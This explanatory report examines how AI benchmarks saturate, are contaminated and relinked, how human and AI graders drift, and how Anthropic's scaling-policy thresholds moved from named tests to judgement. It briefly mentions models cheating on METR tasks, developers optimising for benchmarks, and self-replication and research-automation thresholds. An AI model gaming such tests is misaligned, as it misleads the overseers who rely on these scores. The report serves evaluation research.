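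The best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. However, the two scores come from different sets of problems. For its index, Epoch AI assumes that 40% of the old Tier 4 problems had errors and rescales old scores so that 60% counts as full marks, according to its *Included benchmarks*. The last column applies the same rough correction.

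| Date | Model | Version | Reported score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | Old | About 5% | About 8% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Old | 13% | 22% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Old | 38% | 63% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | New | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The reported gap between the last two models is about 60 points, but rescaling reduces it to about 34. So roughly two-fifths of the apparent gain since March may have come from fixing the test. The rescaling assumes that no model got credit on a faulty problem and that the faulty problems were no harder than the others, and neither assumption is certain.

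It is better to run old models on the new version, and Epoch did this for some of them. Their scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page on the news aggregator backlist. People who had used the old version to rank models were therefore not badly misled. A policy with a pass mark of 50% would have been affected more, because GPT-5.4 Pro would have been clearly below it on the old version and probably above it on the new one.

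The new version was saturated after about three months. Two of its 43 problems are public and Epoch tests on the other 41, so 97.6% presumably means that Astra solved 40 of them. A better model could solve only one more. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a much harder test that Epoch has since added, with 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

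### Revisions at METR

METR's time horizons have changed twice this year for reasons unrelated to the models. In January, METR moved to a revised set of tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1, and published new values for models going back to GPT-4. Values from before and after that change are not directly comparable. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported a further fix that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

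January's table gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. If the full 20% cut applied, its horizon would fall to 256 minutes. METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so that cut equals about four weeks of progress. This is small compared with METR's error bars, and much smaller than the effect of METR's cheating rules on the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. It would still matter for a policy with a five-hour threshold, because the model would have dropped from above the threshold in January to below it in March.

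### Replacing a test and keeping the scale

Exam boards have a similar problem when students take different versions of an exam, and they often solve it with item response theory. Its basic formula predicts a score from the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to a whole benchmark at a time:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

P is the model's expected score, C is its capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

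The formula also shows that the same gain in capability raises the score less as a test saturates. With a slope of 0.1, a 5-point gain in capability raises a score of 50% to 62%, but raises a score of 97% only to about 98%, which is one more task solved on a test with 100 tasks.

A steep test separates similar models well but stops being useful sooner. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML with a slope of 0.08. Models must gain about 13 points of capability to raise their score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points on WeirdML.

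Two versions of a test are easier to link if each score is converted to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). By the formula, the log-odds equal a(C − D), so they rise linearly with capability. Since this holds for both versions, the log-odds on one version are also a linear function of the log-odds on the other.

In this invented example, three anchor models take both versions, and a newer model takes only the new one:

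| Model | Score on old version | Score on new version | Old log-odds | New log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | 50% | 23% | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Anchor 2 | 73% | 40% | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Anchor 3 | 88% | 60% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Newer model | – | 77% | ? | 1.2 |

From one anchor to the next, the new log-odds rise by 0.8 and the old log-odds by 1.0, so the slope of the line is 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25. The line also has to give 0 for the first anchor, which makes it

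old log-odds = 1.5 + 1.25 × new log-odds

For the newer model, this gives log-odds of 1.5 + 1.25 × 1.2 = 3.0, so it would have scored about 95% on the old version. Someone who simply compared its 77% with the third anchor's 88% would have thought the newer model was worse.

The same line can convert a pass mark from the old version to the new one. If a policy set its pass mark at 80% on the old version, the log-odds are 1.39. Solving the equation for the new version gives log-odds of −0.09, or a pass mark of 48%. Keeping the pass mark at 80% would have unintentionally made the policy much more permissive.

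Two anchors are enough to draw a line, and the third can be used to check it. Scores contain chance error, so they won't fall exactly on the line, but an anchor far from it suggests a problem with the link.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index does this on a much larger scale, jointly estimating the capability of 264 models and the difficulty and slope of 59 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Two models' scores can be compared even if the models have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect the benchmarks they took. Since the units are arbitrary, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures everything else relative to them.

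Epoch treats the old and new versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks in the index. If a model has scores on both, the index uses just the new one. The two versions are therefore linked only through other benchmarks that the models share.

Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that new data can shift the estimates for old models. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.3 in one of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one. Such changes are small but can reverse a close ranking. When Claude Fable 5 came out, ProPakistani reported that it had taken first place with 161, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 160. Another edition lists Fable 5 at 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. The uncertainty intervals in that edition run from about 158 to 169 for Fable 5 and 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so the data never showed which was better. A policy that uses an index score therefore has to name the edition too.

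The index also inherits problems from the tests it uses, which still include SWE-bench Verified, for example. Epoch accepts that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would inflate their models' scores on the index. With 59 benchmarks, one contaminated test has a limited effect, but combining many tests doesn't help if newer models were trained on most of them.

### When a link fails

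Linking two tests assumes that they measure the same thing. The Epoch index summarises capability in one number, but models can have similar overall scores and different strengths. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. Suppose testers replaced a general test with one that was mostly programming. The new test would look harder with Astra as the anchor than with Fable 5.1, so the same score on it would convert to a different score on the old test.

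The anchors' scores also have to reflect their actual capabilities. Suppose the old version in the worked example has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. The three anchors then have capabilities of 140, 150 and 160, and the newer model is at 170. If the third anchor had seen some of the old questions in training and scored 95% on the old version instead of 88%, the best-fitting line would be steeper. It would put the newer model at about 183, which is 13 points too high, even though that model never took the old version.

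This is a realistic danger, because contamination tends to get worse over time. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, points out that later models have often seen the questions, or even the full datasets and answers, that evaluators used on earlier models. The safest anchors are models whose training ended before the old test came out. These are also the weakest models, so they provide little information about the upper end of the scale.

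Linking two versions of a test requires models that get middling scores on both. Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. A weaker model might be more informative on the first but would probably score zero on the second, and a score of zero has no finite log-odds. To connect these two tests, Epoch would need other tests of intermediate difficulty. Epoch's index includes a model only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. Testers therefore have to introduce a new version while leading models still get middling scores on the old one.

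Scores from two indexes are also directly comparable only if enough results link their benchmarks. Anthropic runs its own version of the Epoch index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's because so few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public data.

Finally, testers need to be able to rerun the old models in the same way. If a company has withdrawn a model or changed its hosting, testers can't use the model's saved answers instead, because the new version of the test has different questions.

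### Hidden tests

Keeping the questions secret is the most common protection against contamination. Early image-recognition contests took this approach, withholding the answers and scoring entries on a central server. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) traces how secrecy became harder to maintain once developers trained models on much of the web. Test authors began searching for leaks after the fact, and later built tests from material newer than the models' training data.

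GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen old flaws in training, so it also built an internal version of the test from newer material, labelled "June–August 2026". This kind of test has to change constantly, so its scores are comparable over time only if somebody links the versions.

NIST's blind-test programme, launched in July, takes the older approach. Outside organisations supply original datasets that nobody else can access. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the tests involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty and eventually to offer hundreds of tests.

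It is much too early to judge whether the programme works. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks, because there are so few datasets. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to take part. The design should still deal with contamination better than a public benchmark does, particularly if the data providers have never published anything similar.

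Keeping a test private does not prevent saturation, and it may make errors harder to find. FrontierMath was mostly private, and 42% of its problems needed correction. Only the few people with access to a private test can look for its errors, whereas anyone could inspect the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. NIST should have independent experts check a sample of each dataset before using it to compare models.

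Tests can also be hidden from some developers and not others. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of those 28 problems (25%) and 11 of the 20 that OpenAI didn't have (55%), the opposite of what contamination would produce. But with so few problems, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 14 points, so the comparison could easily miss a real 10-point advantage from access.

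### When to retire a test

To check whether a test is saturated, evaluators can compare the gap between the best models with the gap that chance would produce. Suppose two models score 96% and 98% on 100 tasks. The typical chance error in the difference is about 2.4 points, which is larger than the 2-point gap. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 580 tasks. The 100-task test is therefore no use for ranking the leaders, though it can still show that a smaller model is far behind them. Its authors should keep it running long enough to link it to a successor.

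Evaluators should audit the tasks that the best models fail, to find where the test rejects good answers, and a random sample of the tasks they pass, to find where it accepts bad ones. If most of the failures are due to faults in the test, as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, further gains on it mean very little. A faulty test doesn't always have to be abandoned. Epoch repaired FrontierMath, gave the repaired test a new version number and kept the old version available.

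Contamination is harder to detect because the test itself looks the same. The best check is to write fresh questions of the same kind and give both sets to an old model and a new one. The old model should be one whose training ended before the original questions came out. These scores are invented:

| Model | Original questions | Fresh questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 59% | 1 |
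| New model | 85% | 70% | 15 |

The old model's results suggest that the fresh questions are about as hard as the originals. The new model does 14 points worse on them than expected, most likely because it has seen the originals or something close to them. With 200 questions in each set, chance would typically produce a discrepancy of about 6 points, so the evidence is fairly strong, but the comparison is worth repeating. If the result holds up, the authors should replace the original questions, since nobody can reliably make a model forget them.

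Developers have a reason to keep citing a worn-out benchmark if their model leads on it, and to call it broken if their model has fallen behind. A standard that names a test could therefore also set the conditions for replacing it, for example once the three best models all score above 95% and are within chance error of one another. The next version would need to be ready and linked by then, or any policy that relies on the standard would have a threshold but no test to apply it to.

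## Whether open criteria shift between evaluators and over time

Even when the tasks stay fixed, someone has to decide which answers are good enough. A common argument for specified standards is that unwritten criteria shift between graders and over time. The evidence mostly supports this, but written criteria can shift too, partly because people often don't know what to write until they have seen some answers.

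### Criteria that take shape during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for an AI model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes one or more candidate checks, either as program code or as instructions for an AI grader. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

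Nine people who build AI products each tried the tool for up to 40 minutes. In the standard task, an AI model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each one in a sentence, and ignore hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to change their criteria while grading. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted the ones they had. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two of the five first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Participants also differed on whether the hashtag rule excluded the word "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", or only the # sign.

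Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before seeing outputs. They also doubt that more time would have helped, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. This is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people who spent less than an hour on a task that most of them had not chosen. Someone who has graded the same kind of output for years may have much more settled criteria.

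Some participants changed their earlier grades, which keeps the grading consistent. One instead failed outputs that they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with more people in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had worked with a dietitian or tutor, and gave the same task to five AI models. Each participant read a prompt, such as a request for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI-generated answers and revised or added to their criteria.

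All three groups wrote or revised many criteria after seeing the answers. The dietitians' first criteria were about nutrition, such as limits on added sugar. None covered whether the answer was easy to understand, but after reading the answers, each dietitian wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about this. Some additions corrected mistakes. One dietitian had already ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, and also ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them.

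The groups' criteria also became more alike, often because everyone wrote criteria that described features of the answers they had just read. The AI models did this most, and they didn't add criteria for things that were missing. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether people were learning or overfitting to the examples, but their study can't fully separate the two. It also had no group that spent the extra time thinking without seeing answers, so some additions may have come from having longer to think.

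Both studies give standard writers a reason to try a rubric on real outputs before finalizing it. Neither shows how much scores change when criteria shift, because the researchers studied the criteria, not a series of scores.

### Disagreement, severity and change

People use "drift" loosely for three effects that need different remedies. In these invented cases, the graders always look at the same 100 outputs.

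| Effect | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Two graders each pass 60 outputs, but only 45 of them are the same | A clearer rubric, or several graders per output |
| Steady difference in severity | One grader always passes 60, the other always passes 50 | One grader for every model, or a correction |
| Change over time | One grader passes 60 in March and 50 in November | Regrading old outputs |

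Evaluators can keep disagreeing even after they have worked together for a while. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators assessed a chatbot's answers over three rounds. They still disagreed after the researchers simplified the task, because they had different personal thresholds for what counted as a good enough answer. When they gave the same score, they gave different reasons.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of outputs that two graders mark alike, but this can be very misleading when failures are rare. Take two graders who check 100 answers for dangerous content:

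| | Grader 2 fails it | Grader 2 passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 fails it | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Grader 1 passes it | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 90% of the answers. However, 11 answers worried at least one of them, and they agreed on only one of those. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each grader failed the same number of answers but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, pₑ is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. If each grader had failed half the answers and they had still agreed on 90%, pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8.

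Kappa depends on how common failures are, so evaluators shouldn't compare kappas from tests with very different failure rates. Kappa also can't detect a change that two graders share. If both become stricter in the same way, they may agree as much as before while every model's score falls.

Exam boards have studied severity for decades. One common approach is to add the rater to the item response formula:

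ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − task difficulty − rater severity

A student with a 50% chance of passing under an average rater has a 38% chance under one whose severity is 0.5 logits higher. Once examiners have estimated each rater's severity, they can correct for it, but only if it stays constant.

Raters often become more severe or more lenient over time. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, analysed the marks that 16 trained raters gave to the writing of 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days. The raters marked the first day's scripts again at the end. Ten of the 16 were significantly more severe or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Congdon and McQueen concluded that a single correction for each rater's severity might not be enough.

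This applies fairly directly to people who grade AI outputs in long sessions. These raters' severity changed despite training and shared criteria, so a written rubric evidently doesn't prevent such changes. Graders of AI outputs may also have an additional reason to change their standards, because the outputs may improve a great deal between rounds of grading, whereas the pupils' abilities didn't change much in a week.

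### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The largest study of whether open criteria shift uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site gives no rubric, so each voter decides what counts as bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

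For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share over the whole period was about 17%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The ranking hardly moved. In 2024, when people cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which a voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below the voter's quality threshold, and otherwise chooses the better one. If the answers have qualities of 6 and 5, the voter chooses the first when the threshold is 4 and rejects both when it is 7, even though the gap in quality is the same.

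A standard that leaves "good" undefined might still rank models consistently for years, but it can't support a fixed pass mark. Under a policy that required fewer than 20% of answers to be unacceptable, an unchanged model could pass one year and fail the next.

Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- Later voters might be a fussier group. But the same voters became harsher too, by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher on their first recorded vote the later they arrived.
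- People might have started asking harder questions. Controlling for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts and the length of the conversation reduced the trend only to 1.57 points a month.
- The companies might have changed how they served the models. The trend also appears among models whose answers stayed about the same length, though it is smaller.

These checks point to a change in the voters as the most likely explanation, but they aren't conclusive. The records don't include the text of the prompts or answers, and they identify voters by network address, which several people can share. Voters may have become better at noticing mistakes rather than less tolerant of them, and the study can't distinguish the two. It also has no comparison group that used a written rubric.

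In a smaller study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), the same participants rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, both of which included a control idea. The researchers could then subtract each person's change on the control idea from their later ratings. If someone rated the control idea 6 at first and 5 later, an AI idea that they rated 7 in the second wave would count as 8. The correction is simple, but one control idea per person is a weak basis for it. If the person was merely in a bad mood when they rated the control idea the second time, the correction adds a point to every other idea in that wave.

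### When the thing being judged becomes rarer

Levari and colleagues (2018) found a related effect in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*. They showed people 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, blue dots became much rarer as the experiment went on, and they began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Participants who saw a constant share of blue dots did not.

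The effect persisted when the researchers warned people about it and when they offered money for consistent answers. It also appeared in more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more of the neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Safety graders may face similar conditions, because dangerous answers become rarer as models improve. In a hypothetical example, an old model gives 100 clearly harmful answers and 100 borderline ones out of 1,000. The graders count only the clear cases and report a rate of 10%. A new model gives 20 clearly harmful answers and 100 borderline ones out of 1,000, but the graders now also count 60 of the borderline answers and report 8%. The reported rate has fallen by only 20%, although the number of clearly harmful answers has fallen by 80%.

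The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. The participants in the experiments were not professional graders, and the dot task had no rubric with examples of what counts. The Arena results fit the same general pattern, since voters rejected more of the same models' answers as better models arrived. But Chen and colleagues attribute this to voters' standards rising with experience, and voters didn't become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. An evaluator worried about harmful answers becoming rare could mix old ones into each batch so that graders always see about the same share.

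An AI grader that scores each answer in a separate conversation has no record of how common harmful answers were, so this particular effect shouldn't occur. It could occur if the grader reads hundreds of answers in one conversation.

### Replacing an AI grader

Evaluators can also be AI models, and Anthropic, for instance, has used its own models as raters. Companies regularly replace their models, and a new version may apply the same rubric differently. People often assume that it will be stricter.

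Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this assumption in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They gave the same machine-learning research proposals and the same instructions to an older and a newer version of three AI models. Each pair went wrong in a different way:

| Replacement | Effect on the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Higher by about 0.3 standard deviations | Adjust the scale |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Lower for weak proposals, higher for strong ones | Rescore the old outputs |
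| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score | Don't use the new grader |

A single correction for severity can fail, as it would for the newer Gemma model. That model was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third, so adding a constant to all its scores would improve one group and make the other worse. The adjustment for Qwen also works only for the average, and can't be used to infer how the old grader would have scored a particular proposal.

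The new Mistral model's final scores had become useless, but it still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished good proposals from bad ones. Someone who read a few of its comments would probably have thought it was working normally. The same model graded computer code without this problem, so a check in one field doesn't guarantee good grading in another.

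Newer graders aren't always more lenient. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two gave different pass/fail results for a third of the proposals. Adjusting the scale reduced this to 19%, which is still a lot for a policy that depends on a threshold.

A more capable AI model isn't necessarily a better grader. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive sizes of one model and successive releases of another on four sets of judgements. Only the step from the smallest size to the next gave a robust improvement. They also found that asking a grader the same question several times added little, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. For the same reason, agreement between different AI graders is weak evidence that they are right. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a chain of AI models checking one another can become consistent while moving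 away from human judgement, for example by preferring fluent answers to accurate ones.

Even an unchanged AI grader may not follow the written criteria closely. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criteria for 1,000 health conversations, so that a pass should have become a fail. The grader reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of the Gemma cases and 32.2% of the LLaMA cases. A small AI model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, so some reversals may have been imperfect, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large failure. Even when a standard specifies a rubric in detail, the verdict can still depend mostly on the grader's own tendencies.

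### Separating a new grader from a new model

Regrading saved outputs can show how much of a change in scores comes from the grader. For example, a team might ask Model A 200 health questions in March and Model B the same questions in November, then have all of A's saved answers graded again in November.

| | Model A's answers | Model B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| March graders | 70% pass | Not available |
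| November graders | 62% pass | 74% pass |

The published scores rose from 70% to 74%. A's answers didn't change, but their score fell 8 points, so that drop must come from the graders. When the same graders scored both in November, B led A by 12 points. The published gain of 4 points is that 12-point lead minus the 8-point drop.

The team should look at individual answers as well as the average. If 20 of A's 200 answers changed from pass to fail and 4 changed from fail to pass, the net change is 16 answers, or 8 points, with a typical chance error of about 2.4 points. If 50 answers had changed in each direction, the average would have stayed the same even though half the grades had changed. Graders also change some grades by chance, so the team should have them grade a sample twice in the same week for comparison.

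With an AI grader, the team can fill in the missing cell if the March version is still available. Suppose that version passes 80% of B's answers. B then leads A by 10 points under the old grader and by 12 under the new one, so the choice of grader matters little for the comparison. If A had led under the old grader, the two versions would be applying different criteria, and no single adjustment would make their scores comparable. Human graders can't fill in that cell, because they can't go back to how they judged in March.

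The graders shouldn't know which answers are old. The frozen set also needs answers of varying quality, including some close to the pass mark. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 well-chosen examples can be enough to diagnose a grader that works reasonably well. But the new Gemma model was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on their chosen examples and only 0.11 stricter on the wider set of proposals, so it is safer to include a random sample of ordinary outputs too. Since the frozen outputs all come from older models, the team also has to keep adding newer ones, or it will learn little about how graders treat the best answers.

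*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies the method to products that an AI grader monitors continuously. The grader regularly rescores a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. If the gap between its scores and the human labels shifts, the system reports a change of grader. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the system identified the change in all 60 runs. A common alternative, which runs an ordinary significance test each time a new score arrives, raised false alarms in 75% of the data streams where nothing had changed, because with that many tests some will look significant by chance.

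Chen and colleagues found that a looser version of the method works for human voters. Of the 18 unchanged models with many votes that they studied, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in voters' harshness from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from the model's results. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Because the prompts weren't fixed, saved pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter test.

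### When a change in criteria is learning

Removing every change in criteria would also remove improvements. Teachers often update a rubric when they discover a common mistake. Shankar and colleagues compare grading to courts, which never fully settle their criteria because new cases keep arriving. The dietitian who added two more diets to the list to avoid probably improved the criteria. Levari and colleagues make a similar point about rarity. A shopper who finds few yellow bananas should start accepting speckled ones, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen.

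Chen and colleagues add that people's needs may really have grown. An answer that was good enough in 2023 might not be good enough for the work people now do with AI. They recommend publishing one score by a fixed standard and another by the current one. In the health example, a regulator could use the fixed score to see whether Model B is better than Model A, and a hospital could use the current score to see whether B's answers meet the standard its staff now expect.

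To tell learning from drift, the team in the example could take the 20 answers that had changed from pass to fail and ask three things:

1. Can the graders state what changed as a rule? They might say that an answer about a medicine now has to give the maximum dose.
2. Can other people apply the rule? The team gives the March rubric and the new rule to a second group, who don't know how the first group graded. If the second group fails mostly the same answers, the rule explains the change.
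3. Does the new rule find real problems? Pharmacists who know neither set of grades check the 20 newly failed answers and 20 that still pass.

If the pharmacists find 15 of the newly failed answers unsafe and only 3 of the others, the graders have probably learned something. If they find 4 and 3 unsafe, the graders have probably just become stricter. Passing the first two checks isn't enough, because people can state a bad rule clearly and apply it consistently, such as one that fails every answer longer than 300 words.

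The third check needs evidence that doesn't depend on the graders' taste, such as whether a program runs or whether a medical claim is true. Such evidence is much harder to find for qualities like tone or helpfulness. For those, the team can test whether users do worse at their tasks when they get the answers that graders have started to fail. Sometimes there will be no independent evidence, and the team will have to choose a standard and say that it did.

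If the change was learning, the team should add the rule to the rubric, log the revision and regrade the old answers under the new version. If it was drift, retraining the graders on the saved March examples may restore the old standard, and the team can check by regrading again.

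## How Anthropic's thresholds moved from named tests to judgement

Graders can change their criteria without noticing, but a company can also change its criteria openly by rewriting the policy that contains them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023 and logs the changes, so outsiders can follow how the judgement of senior staff replaced a numerical pass mark.

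The table follows one threshold. At first, Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Later it became more concerned with whether a model could automate AI research.

| Version | Date | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Success on at least 50% of a set of autonomy tasks |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic |
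| 3.0 | February 2026 | Ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Ability to replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, with a stricter definition of doubling |

### A pass mark with unfinished tests

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model could reach the third level, ASL-3, either through a "50% aggregate success rate" on the autonomy tasks or by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse. The misuse criterion was open from the beginning, because Anthropic was still developing the tests with outside experts and gave no number for it.

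The 50% figure was also less definite than it looked. The five tasks in the appendix were placeholders, and a later evaluation report counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. Under that rule, a model with a 7% chance of succeeding on each attempt would pass a task about half the time.

Anthropic was more precise about timing, promising to test models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units and triggers the tests at 10. If it is tested at 9 units, it won't trigger them, and its next test will come at 36, past the trigger point but still well below 60.

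If a model reached the pass mark before the stricter safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could then decide that the test had been "overly conservative", but it had to write new tests and revise the policy, with the board's approval, before it resumed training. The policy therefore allowed some judgement after the results were in, though these steps kept Anthropic from using it quickly or quietly.

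### The first year's departures

Anthropic replaced this policy in October 2024, citing the lessons of the first year. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0:

- It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update.
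- Some evaluations left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed to "incorporate more flexibility" into its policies and to track its own compliance better.

Only some of the departures support more flexibility. Anthropic had found better tasks than its placeholder tasks, and it had no technique that could reliably establish a sixfold buffer, so those requirements needed changing. The missing elicitation techniques support less flexibility, because a checklist of required techniques would have made the gap easier to notice before the evaluation ended. An Anthropic researcher later wrote in a forum discussion that the company had significantly under-elicited its models, but that the models were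 so far from the thresholds that better elicitation wouldn't have changed the result.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), version 2.0 required staff to make an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, instead of relying on tests named in advance. Anthropic argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Version 2.0 also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates.

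Anthropic turned the autonomy trigger into a "checkpoint" after deciding that the abilities it originally tested for didn't require ASL-3 protection. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its work on safeguards, but would no longer automatically apply stricter ones. Anthropic announced this revision, so it wasn't drift, but the same score now had different consequences.

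### The dispute over version 2.0

One critic wrote in 2024 that the trigger for safeguards now depended on the personal judgement of Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Employees would design tests as they went along, and the chief executive, who had strong commercial reasons to release models, would review their report. The critic also objected that Anthropic had replaced self-replication as a trigger with the ability to automate AI research, which seemed even more dangerous.

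Another commenter replied that version 1.0 had never fully specified its tests either, and hadn't required Anthropic to design them before a training run. The commenter added that under version 2.0 the chief executive would approve or reject a report that already argued the model was safe, and couldn't simply overrule staff who had found that the model had crossed a threshold.

The critic accepted both points and retracted those parts of the complaint, but still thought the policy had become weaker. In version 1.0, a specific score was at least supposed to trigger the response, whereas in version 2.0 the trigger was the outcome of an internal process that the document mostly didn't describe. The critic suspected that Anthropic had been roughly estimating the risk all along, and was disappointed to see this written into the policy.

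The remaining complaint is fair, because version 2.0 set no score at which Anthropic had to activate safeguards or pause. Under version 1.0, once Anthropic had settled on the tasks, it would have had to do one or the other if a model scored 50%.

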